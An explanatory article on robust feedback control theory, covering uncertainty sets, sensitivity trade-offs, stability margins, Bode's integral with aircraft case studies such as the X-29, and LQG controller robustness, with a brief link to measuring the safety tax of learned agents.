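# The price of guaranteed safety: what robust control theory shows and what it predicts for learned agents

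## What does a guarantee mean in feedback control?

Feedback control is the engineering of devices that measure the results of their actions and adjust accordingly. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the setting and turns the heating up or down; an autopilot corrects an aircraft's heading in the same way. Engineers design these devices using a mathematical model of the room or aircraft, which is never quite right. Robust control theory, which took its present form in the early 1980s, is the study of what engineers can still guarantee about a device despite that error, and how much performance they must give up to guarantee it.

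### The plant, the model and the set around it

Engineers call any system under control the plant. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) opens with the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii. Its ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments, which must stay aligned as a single mirror despite wind, cooling air and changes in the pull of gravity as the telescope turns. Sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments are out of line. A controller compares the readings with their ideal values and computes forces for three pistons behind each segment. The pistons move the segments, and the sensors take new readings, which return to the controller in a feedback loop.

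An engineer who knew the mirror perfectly, and every gust in advance, could often compute the right forces beforehand, without sensors. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, give three reasons for using feedback: nobody knows the disturbances exactly, nobody has an exact model, and some plants are unstable, meaning they move away from their resting point unless something keeps correcting them. A stick balanced upright on the palm is an example.

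To model the mirror, the engineer writes down Newton's laws, puts in measured masses and dimensions, and simplifies, for example by treating each segment as rigid. The result is a single model, called the nominal model, which the engineer uses to design the controller. Nominal performance is how well the controller does if that model is exactly right.

No model matches the real system exactly, so Doyle and colleagues hold that a useful model must include its own uncertainty. They replace the single plant with a set of possible plants, called the uncertainty set. A narrow set might describe a weight on a spring where only the damping coefficient is uncertain, lying somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. A broader set might allow the true plant to differ from the nominal model by up to a stated percentage at each frequency of vibration. That percentage normally grows with frequency because simple models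 leave out fast vibrations, and Skogestad and Postlethwaite remark that it always exceeds 100% at some frequency.

A guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds for every plant in the set. The property may be stability alone, meaning that errors die out instead of growing, or it may also include a bound on the size of the errors.

A controller can perform well on average without providing a guarantee. Suppose a thousand slightly different copies of a machine all use the same controller. If 999 run well and one becomes unstable, the controller is excellent for the typical machine but gives no guarantee for the collection. Another controller might keep all thousand stable but respond rather sluggishly. The best-known designs for average performance, LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) controllers, minimise an average cost on the nominal model alone. Skogestad and Postlethwaite concede that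 optimising some average may give better performance than preparing for the worst case when the worst plant rarely or never occurs.

A model error can make a stable linear feedback loop unstable, which no outside disturbance can do, however large. The error's effect depends on the controller's commands, which depend on the measured output, which depends on the commands, so the error can grow as it goes round the loop. The mathematics therefore has to include the set of plants explicitly, rather than treat model error as one more disturbance. Even then, the proof covers only the plants in the set, and no proof can show that the real mirror is one of them. Doyle and colleagues call this a "leap of faith" that engineers can make more manageable but never eliminate.

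### Why S and T add up to one

The theory treats each frequency separately. If the input to a stable linear system (one in which twice the input gives twice the output) is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and shifted in time. Engineers represent both changes with a single complex number, whose length is the amplification and whose angle, called the phase, gives the shift. This number is P for the plant and C for the controller. A signal that travels once round the loop is multiplied by both, so the loop gain is L = PC.

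Suppose now that a disturbance d adds itself to the output y. The controller measures y and pushes the other way, and its push arrives at the output as −Ly. The output is therefore y = d − Ly, which gives

y = S d, with S = 1/(1 + L).

S is the sensitivity. Where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance; where |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. Next, leave out the disturbance and let the sensor be wrong by an amount n. The controller reacts to y + n, so that y = −L(y + n), and

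y = −T n, with T = L/(1 + L).

T is the complementary sensitivity. The two fractions have the same denominator, and their sum is

S + T = (1 + L)/(1 + L) = 1.

|S| and |T| cannot both be below one half at the same frequency, because S and T must sum to 1. This conflict arises because the sensor's reading mixes the plant's real movement with the sensor's own error. A loop that reacts strongly to the reading cancels disturbances but also copies the sensor's errors into the plant, while a loop that reacts weakly hardly does either. Chen writes in *Principles of feedback design* that the loop gain |L| should be far above 1 to cancel disturbances and far below 1 to keep out sensor errors. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, typical commands and disturbances are slow while measurement noise tends to be fast, so engineers usually make |L| large at low frequencies and small at high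 ones.

T also governs how large a model error the loop can stand. If the true plant is (1 + δ)P, the quantity 1 + L, which decides stability, becomes

1 + (1 + δ)L = (1 + L)(1 + δT).

If |δT| stays below 1 at every frequency, the new factor cannot be zero, and a stable loop remains stable provided that the error does not change the number of unstable poles (growing modes) of the uncontrolled plant. The loop therefore tolerates relative errors smaller than 1/|T|. Doyle and colleagues also prove that if the permitted error reaches 1/|T| at some frequency, the set contains a plant that the controller fails to stabilise, so the test is exact for a set of this shape.

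### What feedback buys

In a loop with L = 9, commands reach the output multiplied by T = 9/10 = 0.900. If the plant's gain rises by 20%, through ageing or a bad model, L becomes 10.8 and T becomes 10.8/11.8 = 0.915, an increase of 1.7%. An amplifier set to 0.900 without feedback would have risen to 1.080. If the plant's gain falls by 20% instead, T drops by 2.4% to 0.878. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives the rule for small changes as dT/T = S dP/P, which means that the relative error of the closed loop is the relative error of the plant times the sensitivity S. Here S is 0.1, so the rule predicts a change of 2%. The exact changes are slightly below and above 2% because S also changes with the plant's gain.

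Harold Black developed the first feedback amplifiers on this principle in 1927, for telephone lines. He took an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and gave up most of it to make the rest dependable. According to Skogestad and Postlethwaite, his patent application failed at first, apparently because the improvement he claimed seemed so unlikely.

Feedback provides robustness here, but it uses up surplus gain. A loop with high gain can also become unstable, even if the plant is stable without feedback.

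### How close is the loop to instability?

In a real loop, L varies with frequency. Actuators, sensors and the plant respond with some lag, and the phase lag usually grows with frequency. Where it reaches 180 degrees, the sine wave comes back upside down, so a correction meant to oppose the error reinforces it. If the amplification at that frequency is exactly 1, then L = −1, the denominator 1 + L is zero, and an oscillation sustains itself. Skogestad and Postlethwaite show this on a slow plant that at first moves in the wrong direction after each command. With a controller gain below 2.5, the loop settles. At 2.5 it oscillates indefinitely with a period of 15.2 seconds, and above 2.5 the oscillations grow.

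The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the additional lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where |L| = 1. An example in Lessard's *Stability margins* has a gain margin of 11 and a phase margin of about 45 degrees. Common rules of thumb are a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 30 degrees. When Skogestad and Postlethwaite tune their slow plant by the popular Ziegler–Nichols rules from 1942, they get only 1.63 and 19.4 degrees, and an unmodelled delay of 1.44 seconds would destabilise the loop.

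Each margin is a guarantee for a particular uncertainty set, and the MIT lecture *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) restates the margins in this form. A gain margin covers plants whose gain is wrong but whose phase is exactly right, and a phase margin covers the reverse. A plant with small errors in both belongs to neither set, and Doyle and colleagues warn that both margins can be large even when small simultaneous changes in gain and phase destabilize the loop.

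The peak sensitivity Ms, the largest value of |S| over all frequencies, does not have this gap. Since |S| = 1/|1 + L|, and |1 + L| is the distance in the complex plane from L to the critical point −1, the shortest such distance is 1/Ms. A bound on the phase margin (PM) follows by school geometry. At the frequency where |L| = 1, L lies on the unit circle, at an angle from −1 equal to the phase margin. The straight line between the two points has length 2 sin(PM/2), and that length cannot be less than 1/Ms. Hence

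phase margin ≥ 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)).

The gain margin is likewise at least Ms/(Ms − 1). An Ms of 2 gives a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29.0 degrees. According to Åström, an Ms of 1.4 raises these minimums to 3.5 and 42 degrees. The badly tuned loop above has an Ms of 3.92, so at its worst frequency, feedback makes disturbances almost four times as large as they would be without control.

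### Three costs that look alike

A controller with a guarantee often performs worse on the nominal model than one designed for that model alone. The loss can come from a limit that applies to every controller, from a trade-off between two design goals, or from conservatism in the proof.

The plainest example of a limit is S + T = 1, which follows from the definitions and holds for any choice of C. A less obvious one is Bode's integral, a law about the sum of log |S| over all frequencies. The University of Newcastle in Australia, in a description of its research, attributes such limits to a system's intrinsic dynamics and structure, so an engineer can work them out before choosing a design technique. Getting around them requires changing the system. Doyle and colleagues suggest an experiment that moves only the sensor: a stick that is easy to balance on the palm while one looks at its top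 becomes impossible to balance while one looks only at the bottom.

*Control Engineering and Controller Design* (Boyd and Barratt, 1991) illustrates trade-offs by plotting actuator effort against the error that remains in the output, for a system with one actuator and some noise. A shaded region contains every pair of values that some controller achieves, and no controller can reach the blank region beyond it. Along the edge between the two, less error always means more effort. This edge is the frontier of best designs, and the designer has to pick a point on it. *Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design* treats robustness and sensitivity to noise in the same way, and finds the exact curve by computer for a typical plant. A loss along the frontier is real, but it results from the designer's choice, and someone with other priorities could pick a different point.

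Conservatism is performance given up because the proof covers cases that cannot occur or uses a loose bound. An exercise by Doyle and colleagues illustrates this with a simple plant. Without control, the plant's output grows at a rate a, or decays if a is negative. A constant controller gain c changes the rate to a − c, so the loop is stable whenever c is larger than a. If a lies between −50 and 5, any c above 5 stabilizes the loop.

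Suppose the engineer tries to prove this with a standard robust-stability test, which allows errors of equal size in all directions around the nominal model. If the nominal model has a = 0, the permitted error must be 50 to reach −50, and the test requires a c above 50 because it also covers a plant with a = 50, which does not exist. With ten times the necessary gain, the nominal plant lets sensor noise through over a range of frequencies ten times as wide. If the engineer instead puts the nominal model at −22.5, the middle of the interval, the permitted error shrinks to 27.5 and the same test requires only a c above 5, which is the correct bound. The excess gain came entirely from where the engineer had put the centre. Real cases are seldom so easy to fix. Doyle and colleagues deliberately accept some conservatism because simple, round sets keep the mathematics tractable, and they note that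 a better controller for the true, smaller set may exist even though nobody can find it.

The same three possibilities arise for learned agents, which are controllers and AI systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit design based on a model. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the loss of ordinary capability that a safety measure causes. Researchers quantify it by comparing performance on ordinary tasks with and without the safety measure.

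Such a comparison measures the distance between two systems but doesn't show where the frontier lies. Someone who tested the small plant above with c = 6 and then with c = 51 would record much more noise in the second case and might attribute it to the safety requirement, even though a better-placed nominal model would have given a valid guarantee with almost no added noise. A loss can be called unavoidable only if there is a proof that no controller does better, and calling it a trade-off requires at least an estimate of the frontier. The design may also simply be poor. Boyd and Barratt observe that an engineer who fails to find a suitable controller cannot be sure that none exists, since another method or another engineer might find one.

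## Why must feedback make some errors worse?

Bode's sensitivity integral implies that a feedback loop that shrinks disturbances at some frequencies must enlarge them at others. Hendrik Bode, who worked on amplifiers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the integral in 1945. It holds for every linear controller that keeps the loop stable, so it can show that no such controller will meet a given specification.

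### The integral and its premises

Stating the law requires more than the loop's response to steady sine waves. Engineers write the loop gain L as a function of a complex number s. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response to a steady sine wave of frequency ω in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). Other values of s represent signals that grow or die away. A pole is a value of s at which L becomes infinite. A pole p is unstable if its real part is positive, which puts it in the right half of the complex plane. The corresponding motion of the uncontrolled plant then grows like e^(pt).

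Chen (2023), in *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem*, states the law as

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ p,

where the sum runs over the unstable poles of L. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks a disturbance and positive where feedback enlarges it. If L has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero and the two areas are exactly equal. Each unstable pole adds π times its real part to the area of enlargement. Bode's own version covered only the case without unstable poles, and Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, credit the extension to Freudenberg and Looze (1985), in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*.

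The law requires a linear loop that does not change with time and is stable once closed. It also requires L to fall off at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequencies, and this condition explains why some errors grow. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) proves that |S| cannot exceed 1 while the phase of L stays within 90 degrees of zero, because L then has no negative real part and |1 + L| is at least 1. When L falls off as 1/s², its lag approaches 180 degrees, so L becomes a small negative number and |1 + L| drops below 1, which makes |S| greater than 1.

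If L = 200/(s(s + 20)), then |S| is less than 1 below 10 rad/s and greater than 1 above it. Feedback removes 90% of a disturbance at 1 rad/s, but at 18 rad/s, the worst frequency, it makes the disturbance 27% larger.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) shows that if L falls only as 1/s, the integral drops by κπ/2, where κ is the limit of sL for large s. For L = 10/s, the sensitivity is s/(s + 10), whose magnitude is below 1 at every frequency, and the integral is −15.7. In theory, LQR controllers that measure every state produce loops of this kind.

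Muramatsu uses the same exception in a controller for disturbances that almost repeat themselves, such as the torque ripple of a motor. With one of his settings the integral is −157, and he can widen the bands of suppressed frequencies without enlarging disturbances at the frequencies between them. This requires the phase of L to stay within 90 degrees up to the highest frequency that the sampling rate allows. When he chooses cut-off frequencies that take the phase outside that range, the bumps between the bands return even though the integral is still negative. Actuators and sensors also add lags, and once these make L fall as 1/s², the integral of a loop without unstable poles is zero again.

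### Two proofs

The usual proof applies Cauchy's theorem to the logarithm of S. Suppose that L has no unstable poles. Then S is never zero in the right half-plane, and because the closed loop is stable, S is never infinite there either. The logarithm of S is therefore smooth throughout the right half-plane, so by the theorem its integral around any closed path there is zero.

We can choose a path that runs up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane. On a large semicircle L is tiny, so ln S = −ln(1 + L) is almost exactly −L, whose size is at most a constant divided by R². The semicircle has length πR, so its contribution shrinks to zero like 1/R as R grows. The integral along the axis must then be zero too. Along the axis, the phases at positive and negative frequencies cancel, leaving twice the integral of ln|S| from zero to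 infinity.

This argument fails when there is an unstable pole p, because S is zero at s = p and its logarithm is infinite there. Frazzoli fixes this by multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p), which cancels the zero. On the imaginary axis this factor has magnitude 1, since jω is equally far from p and −p, so the product has the same magnitude as S at every frequency. On the semicircle of radius R, the logarithm of the factor is about 2p/s. This shrinks as 1/R, but the path lengthens as R, so the contribution to the integral stays at 2πp however large the semicircle becomes. Half of this amount corresponds to the positive frequencies.

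Chen's second proof needs only ordinary calculus, and it shows more plainly what feedback cannot alter. S is a ratio of two polynomials. The numerator is zero at the poles of L, the open-loop poles, and the denominator is zero at the poles of the closed loop. When all of them are real, direct integration gives

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = (π/2)(Σ|open-loop poles| − Σ|closed-loop poles|).

If L falls off at least as fast as 1/s², feedback can move the poles but cannot change their sum. Consider L = 8/((s − 1)(s + 5)), with open-loop poles at +1 and −5. The closed-loop poles are the roots of s² + 4s + 3, which are −1 and −3. Both pairs add up to −4. The integral is (π/2)(6 − 4) = π, as required for one unstable pole at 1. In this loop |S| is √((ω² + 25)/(ω² + 9)), which is above 1 at every frequency and reaches 1.67 for constant disturbances. The controller therefore stabilises the plant but amplifies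 disturbances at every frequency. A higher gain would suppress slow disturbances but raise the peak of |S| at other frequencies.

### Why the bump cannot be spread thin

Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. Suppose a specification requires |S| = 0.1 at every frequency up to 10 rad/s. Since ln 0.1 is −2.303, the area under ln |S| over that range is −23.0, and an equal positive area above 10 rad/s must offset it. If that area is spread evenly over the next 40 rad/s, ln |S| is 23.0/40 = 0.576 there, so |S| = 1.78. If it is packed into the next 10 rad/s, |S| = 10, and the loop amplifies disturbances at those frequencies tenfold. The guaranteed phase margin falls from 33 degrees in the wider case to less than 6 in the narrower one. An unstable pole at 3 rad/s would add another 9.4 to the positive area required.

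| Width of the bump | Peak sensitivity, no unstable pole | Peak sensitivity, unstable pole at 3 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rad/s | 10.0 | 25.7 |
| 40 rad/s | 1.78 | 2.25 |
| 400 rad/s | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 4,000 rad/s | 1.006 | 1.008 |

Frequency has no upper limit, so the area can in principle be spread very thinly, as in the last rows, but doing so puts severe constraints on the loop. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, made this point in *Respect the Unstable*, the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society (Stein, 1989; printed as Stein, 2003). To hold |S| at 1.006 out to 4,000 rad/s, L has to stay on a circle of radius 0.994 around the point −1 over that whole range. L therefore has to die away along a prescribed curve, at frequencies where the engineer may not know the plant's response even to within 100%.

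Stein therefore defines the available bandwidth, Ωa, as the frequency up to which the loop gain can be kept close to its design value. Beyond Ωa, the engineer can guarantee only that |L| drops quickly, which limits the area there. For example, if |L| is 0.1 at 50 rad/s and falls as 1/ω² from there, the area beyond 50 rad/s is at most about 5 in magnitude, and its sign is not known in advance. Nearly all of the 23.0 must fit below Ωa, and because that range is finite, the area produces a peak of definite height.

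Stein proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one frequency to another but never get rid of any. He compared modern design software to a powerful digging machine run by remote control. Its operator may not notice that it has dug too deep and piled the dirt at high frequencies, where nothing supports it.

The total limits every design, but the designer chooses where the bump goes, and the best place depends on the disturbances. Ruth and colleagues compared five settings of a controller for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft. Raising the bandwidth from half the reference value to one and a half times that value raised Ms from 1.34 to 3.29. The reference setting had a gain margin of about 2.5 and a phase margin of 44 degrees, which most engineers would accept. They then simulated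 a disturbance with a constant part, a slow part and a part at 1.5 rad/s, close to the bump. Of the three controllers tested on this disturbance, the least aggressive let the least torque through to the spacecraft.

The same thing happened on NASA's SORCE satellite, which was launched in 2003 to measure the sun's radiation and used star trackers to find its direction. Engineers first tuned its controller in the usual way, for the highest bandwidth that left generous margins. The star trackers' noise fell at the frequencies where the loop amplified disturbances, and raising the bandwidth enough to move the amplification away from the noise would have left too little margin. Halving the bandwidth improved the pointing and raised the phase margin from 45 to 60 degrees. The X-ray telescope NuSTAR had strong disturbances near 0.1 cycles per second, and its designers also chose the lower of two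 gains.

Economists have found the same law in monetary policy. Brock, Durlauf and Rondina (2008), in *Design Limits and Dynamic Policy Analysis*, assume that a central bank cannot counter a shock before it hits. In a model with one variable that depends only on its own past, any change of policy rule that reduces fluctuations at some frequencies amplifies them at others. When they compared the rules of three chairmen of the US Federal Reserve in a model of inflation and output, Paul Volcker's stood out for lower inflation but larger slow swings in output.

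### Zeros and delays

Some plants at first move in the wrong direction after a command. They have a zero in the right half-plane, which is a value z of s with a positive real part where the plant's transfer function is zero. No stable loop can remove this zero. Johansson explains in lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm that any internally stable loop must have S(z) = 1 and T(z) = 0 at such a zero, and S(p) = 0 and T(p) = 1 at an unstable pole p.

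These fixed values lead to a stricter law. Ruth and colleagues give it for a real zero z and a plant without unstable poles:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| · 2z/(z² + ω²) dω = 0.

The new factor is a weight that shrinks at high frequencies. Its total over all frequencies is only π, and half of that lies below ω = z. High frequencies therefore contribute little, and spreading the bump thinly across them would no longer help, even with infinite available bandwidth. If z is 10 rad/s, holding |S| at 0.1 up to 1 rad/s forces a peak of at least 1.17. Holding it there up to 5 rad/s raises this minimum to 2.6, and holding it there up to 10 rad/s raises it to 10. Ruth and colleagues accordingly advise a closed-loop bandwidth of no more than about half the slowest such zero.

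A plant with an unstable pole p as well has to satisfy

peak |S| ≥ |z + p|/|z − p|.

The proof again uses Frazzoli's factor, (s + p)/(s − p). Multiplying S by it leaves the size of S on the imaginary axis unchanged and removes the zero at p. If a function is smooth throughout the right half-plane, its size there never exceeds its largest value on the imaginary axis. Since S(z) = 1, the product at s = z equals (z + p)/(z − p), so |S| must be at least that large somewhere on the axis. With p = 1, the bound is a harmless 1.5 for z = 5, but it rises to 3 for z = 2 and 11 for z = 1.2. When the pole and the zero nearly coincide, no controller gives a usable loop.

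Delays set a similar limit on T. If a time τ passes between a measurement and its effect, then

peak |T| ≥ e^(pτ).

If a plant has a real unstable pole p and the loop has delay τ, an error grows by the factor e^(pτ) before the first correction arrives. The peak magnitude of the complementary sensitivity T must be at least this large. The proof removes the delay from T, which leaves |T| unchanged on the imaginary axis, and then evaluates the remainder at s = p. A large peak amplifies sensor noise. It also means that a small model error can destabilise the loop, because the loop tolerates relative model errors only up to 1/|T|. Looze and Freudenberg (1991), in *Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles*, had earlier derived a lower bound on this peak for unstable plants from a related integral.

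### Balancing a stick

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) applies these bounds to a person balancing a stick on one hand. In its model, the stick is a weight at two thirds of its height, a distance l from the hand, and the arm is a cart that moves along a line. The unstable pole is √((M + m)g/(Ml)), where M is the mass of the arm, m is the mass of the weight and g is the acceleration of gravity. A shorter stick falls faster and so has a larger pole. The mass of the stick hardly matters, and in the model even a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it will tire the arm.

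The zero depends on where the person looks. Someone who watches a point below the weight can see that point stand still while the stick is swinging. The zero, √(g/(l − l₀)), sets the frequency at which this happens, where l₀ is the height of the point above the hand. Someone who watches the weight or a point above it has no such zero. For an arm of 3.25 kilograms and a weight of 0.1 kilograms, the paper's formula gives the following lower bounds.

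| Length of stick | Point watched | Delay | Smallest possible peak of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Upper third | 0.2 s | 1.9 |
| 1.5 m | Upper third | 0.3 s | 2.6 |
| 1.5 m | Upper third | 0.5 s | 4.9 |
| 0.75 m | Upper third | 0.3 s | 3.9 |
| 0.375 m | Upper third | 0.3 s | 6.7 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m above the hand | 0.3 s | 15.8 |

A delay of 0.3 seconds is typical for human vision and reaction. Looking too low on a long stick does far more harm than halving its length. For someone who looks only at the hand, the bound is above 300 because the pole and the zero are almost equal. A model error of a third of a percent could then make them drop the stick.

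Leong and Doyle suggest a test that shows the effect of delay without a stick. A hand shaken in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks sharp when the head shakes just as fast. Both cases use the same eye muscles, but tracking the hand relies on slow vision, while steadying the gaze against the head's movement relies on a fast reflex from the inner ear. Leong and Doyle admit that their stick model is grossly oversimplified, since a real stick falls in three dimensions. The table is best read for its ordering, which anyone can check with an extendable pointer.

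### The X-29

Stein used the broomstick to introduce the X-29, a research plane with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so any upward pitch produced a force that pitched it up further. The designers wanted some instability, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and reduces lift. They had aimed for slight instability at supersonic speed, but the centre of lift moves forward when an aircraft slows down. Below the speed of sound the unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, which would have made flying the X-29 by hand like balancing a stick one foot long.

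Several teams designed control laws for it with the optimisation methods of the day. None met the military specification, which required a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of 2). The teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. Stein, whose company was involved, later showed that they could have predicted the failure to meet the specification with a short calculation.

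He first estimated the available bandwidth, Ωa, from the limits of the aircraft's components. The sensors worked well up to about 120 rad/s and the actuators up to about 70. The airflow over the control surfaces was predictable up to about 100 rad/s. The fuselage began to bend at about 40 rad/s, and the flight computer, which took 80 samples a second, could pass signals faithfully up to 30 or 40. He therefore set Ωa to 40 rad/s.

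Next he assumed the most favourable shape for |S|. It rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches Ms at Ω1, the frequency up to which the pilot needs good control. It stays flat at Ms up to Ωa, so that the bump is as low as possible, and equals 1 from there on. The area up to Ω1 is Ω1(ln Ms − 1), and the area from there to Ωa is (Ωa − Ω1) ln Ms. Bode's integral requires them to add up to πp:

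Ω1(ln Ms − 1) + (Ωa − Ω1) ln Ms = πp.

The two terms in Ω1 ln Ms cancel, which leaves

Ms = exp[(πp + Ω1)/Ωa].

With p = 6, Ω1 = 3 and Ωa = 40 rad/s, Ms is exp(21.85/40), or 1.73. The instability contributes 18.85 of the 21.85, and the pilot's demand for good control contributes the other 3. A stable aircraft with the same hardware would have an Ms of 1.08. An Ms of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of about 34 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees would require an Ms of 1.31 or less, and so either hardware with twice the available bandwidth or an aircraft with its unstable pole below 2.5 rad/s.

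Ms sets only a minimum for the phase margin, and a particular loop may have more, so the calculation does not prove that 45 degrees was out of reach. Stein therefore also rounded the corners of his ideal shape to get a loop that could exist, which had a phase margin of 35 degrees. Flight measurements closely matched this loop. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification, and it then completed 374 test flights without an accident. Stein's rule of thumb for later aircraft was an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole, compared with less than seven times for the X-29.

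Bode's integral assumes a linear loop, and an unstable plant can become impossible to control when that assumption fails. If the plant's error x grows at the rate px and its actuator can push back with a force of at most U, even full force cannot stop the growth once x exceeds U/p. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have a similar effect. When Stein simulated his X-29 loop with such limits, the response overshot small commands by about 100% but settled, while a slightly larger command sent the aircraft out of control.

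Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces could not move fast enough, and crashed again in 1993 for similar reasons. Stein put the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the same class, though he stressed that this simplified reading was his own. At low power the reactor was unstable, with a pole of 1.5 to 2 rad/s, no worse than a ten-foot broomstick balanced on end. But the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When the power began to rise, the automatic controls drove the available rods in at full speed, but this came too late and had too little effect.

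### How good is the quick estimate?

NASA's X-59, a supersonic aircraft with a quiet sonic boom, is also unstable in pitch, and its designers were having trouble with the same generic margins. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked Stein's calculation using detailed models of the X-29 to learn how to choose Ωa for the new aircraft.

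Grauer confirmed the value of 40 rad/s but not Stein's reasons for it. The X-29's fuselage did not begin to bend until about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough for frequencies well above 40. The slowest part was the actuator, whose lag set in at 20 rad/s. Grauer rebuilt one of the control loops in stages and estimated the available bandwidth at each. He found about 25 rad/s with the actuator, the airframe and the basic controller. Adding the sensor and some filters reduced it to 16. Adding a network to the controller that advances the phase to compensate for lags raised it to 40. The integral of ln|S| was 9.5872 at all three stages, which is π times the model's unstable pole of 3.0517.

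The conserved area is thus exact, but the designer partly determines the available bandwidth, Ωa. Stein had described Ωa as a property of the hardware, known before design begins. An engineer who used the actuator's 20 rad/s as Ωa would have predicted an Ms of 3.0 for the X-29 and might have given up on the aircraft.

The detailed models were also less robust than Stein's curve suggested. For the most unstable flight condition, with a pole of about 5.1 rad/s, his formula gives an Ms of 1.6, but the model with the digital controller had 2.7 and the one with the analogue backup had 2.0. Some of the gap comes from how much performance the designers wanted. When Grauer fitted Stein's shape to the digital version, Ω1 was 12.6 rad/s rather than 3. The two controllers were on almost the same airframe, so the difference between them reflects a design trade-off, and the only limit is the area they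 share. Ms also bounds the phase margin only loosely. A third model in Grauer's figures, with an Ms of 1.8, had a phase margin of exactly 45 degrees, while the bound guarantees only 32.

The X-59's worst pole is about 3.1 rad/s, half that of the X-29, but its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 rad/s, and it uses the same actuator. Grauer set Ωa to 25 rad/s based on the hardware and varied Ω1 from 1 to 10. He compared the resulting curves with 203 models from across the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes, and the actual peaks were higher than the curves predicted. Many were too high to guarantee a gain margin of 2, let alone a phase margin of 45 degrees. Yet when he computed the margins directly, he found them acceptable, though by then engineers had worked out lower requirements for this aircraft and its mission.

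Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is "too imprecise" to set limits for a design, and he prefers detailed models and simulations once they exist. Ruth and colleagues recommend using the integral early in a project, before those models and simulations exist, when the team can still ask for a faster actuator, a shorter delay or a less unstable airframe.

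## Why do optimal LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins?

LQG controllers, which minimise an average cost on the nominal model, belong to a family of optimal control methods developed around 1960. According to *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), papers on these methods dominated the control literature in the years that followed. In 1978 John Doyle showed that an arbitrarily small error in the plant's gain can make a system with an LQG controller unstable. This can happen because the average cost does not account for errors in the model. Bode's integral does not force the result, since a much simpler controller for the same plant has generous margins.

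### The regulator and the filter

An LQG controller has two halves. The first is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, which needs a sensor for every state, meaning every position, speed or other quantity that determines how the plant will move next. The designer chooses one weight for errors in the state and another for control effort, and the regulator minimises the weighted sum of their squares over time. The best command is always a fixed multiple of the state. For a plant with a single state x and command u,

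dx/dt = ax + u, with cost ∫(qx² + u²) dt,

the best command is u = −kx, where

k = a + √(a² + q).

If a is 1, an error grows like e^t without control. With q = 99, the gain k is 11 and the error decays like e^(−10t). As q approaches zero, the objective penalizes almost nothing but control effort, but the gain cannot fall to zero because the error would keep growing. The gain approaches 2a, twice the value needed to stop the growth.

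Most plants have fewer sensors than states, and the sensors are noisy. The second half of the controller, the Kalman filter, therefore estimates the state by running the nominal model alongside the plant with the same commands. It compares the predicted measurement with the real one and corrects the estimate by a multiple of the difference. The best multiple grows with the strength of the random disturbances relative to the sensor noise.

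LQG control passes the filter's estimate to the regulator in place of the true state. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, this combination has the lowest average cost of all controllers, a result known as the separation principle. MIT OpenCourseWare's *LQG Robustness* (2008) adds that the design always stabilises the nominal model and a computer can produce it quickly.

### Margins with a sensor for every state

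The regulator on its own is remarkably robust. For the one-state plant, L = k/(s − a), and substituting the formula for k gives

|1 + L|² = 1 + q/(ω² + a²).

The last term is never negative, so |1 + L| is at least 1 and |S| is at most 1 at every frequency. Rudolf Kalman proved the same inequality for larger plants. For those plants, the last term is the weighted size of the state's response to a sine wave at the input, which is also never negative.

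Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace the regulator's gain and phase margins to this inequality. It keeps L outside a circle of radius 1 around the critical point −1. With Ms equal to 1, the bound given earlier guarantees a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. The circle also covers the real axis from −2 to 0, so L can cross the negative real axis only at −2 or further out, and only a cut in gain to half or less can bring that crossing to −1. The loop therefore stays stable when the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, however large. In the one-state plant, the limit is one half because k is always at least twice the gain needed for stability.

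Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983) proved in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* that these margins also hold for optimal regulators of nonlinear plants, provided that the command enters the equations linearly and its cost is quadratic. A steeper penalty on large commands weakens the guarantee. If the cost grows as u⁴, their condition allows the gain to fall only to three quarters of its design value. They also stress that the regulator must measure every state exactly.

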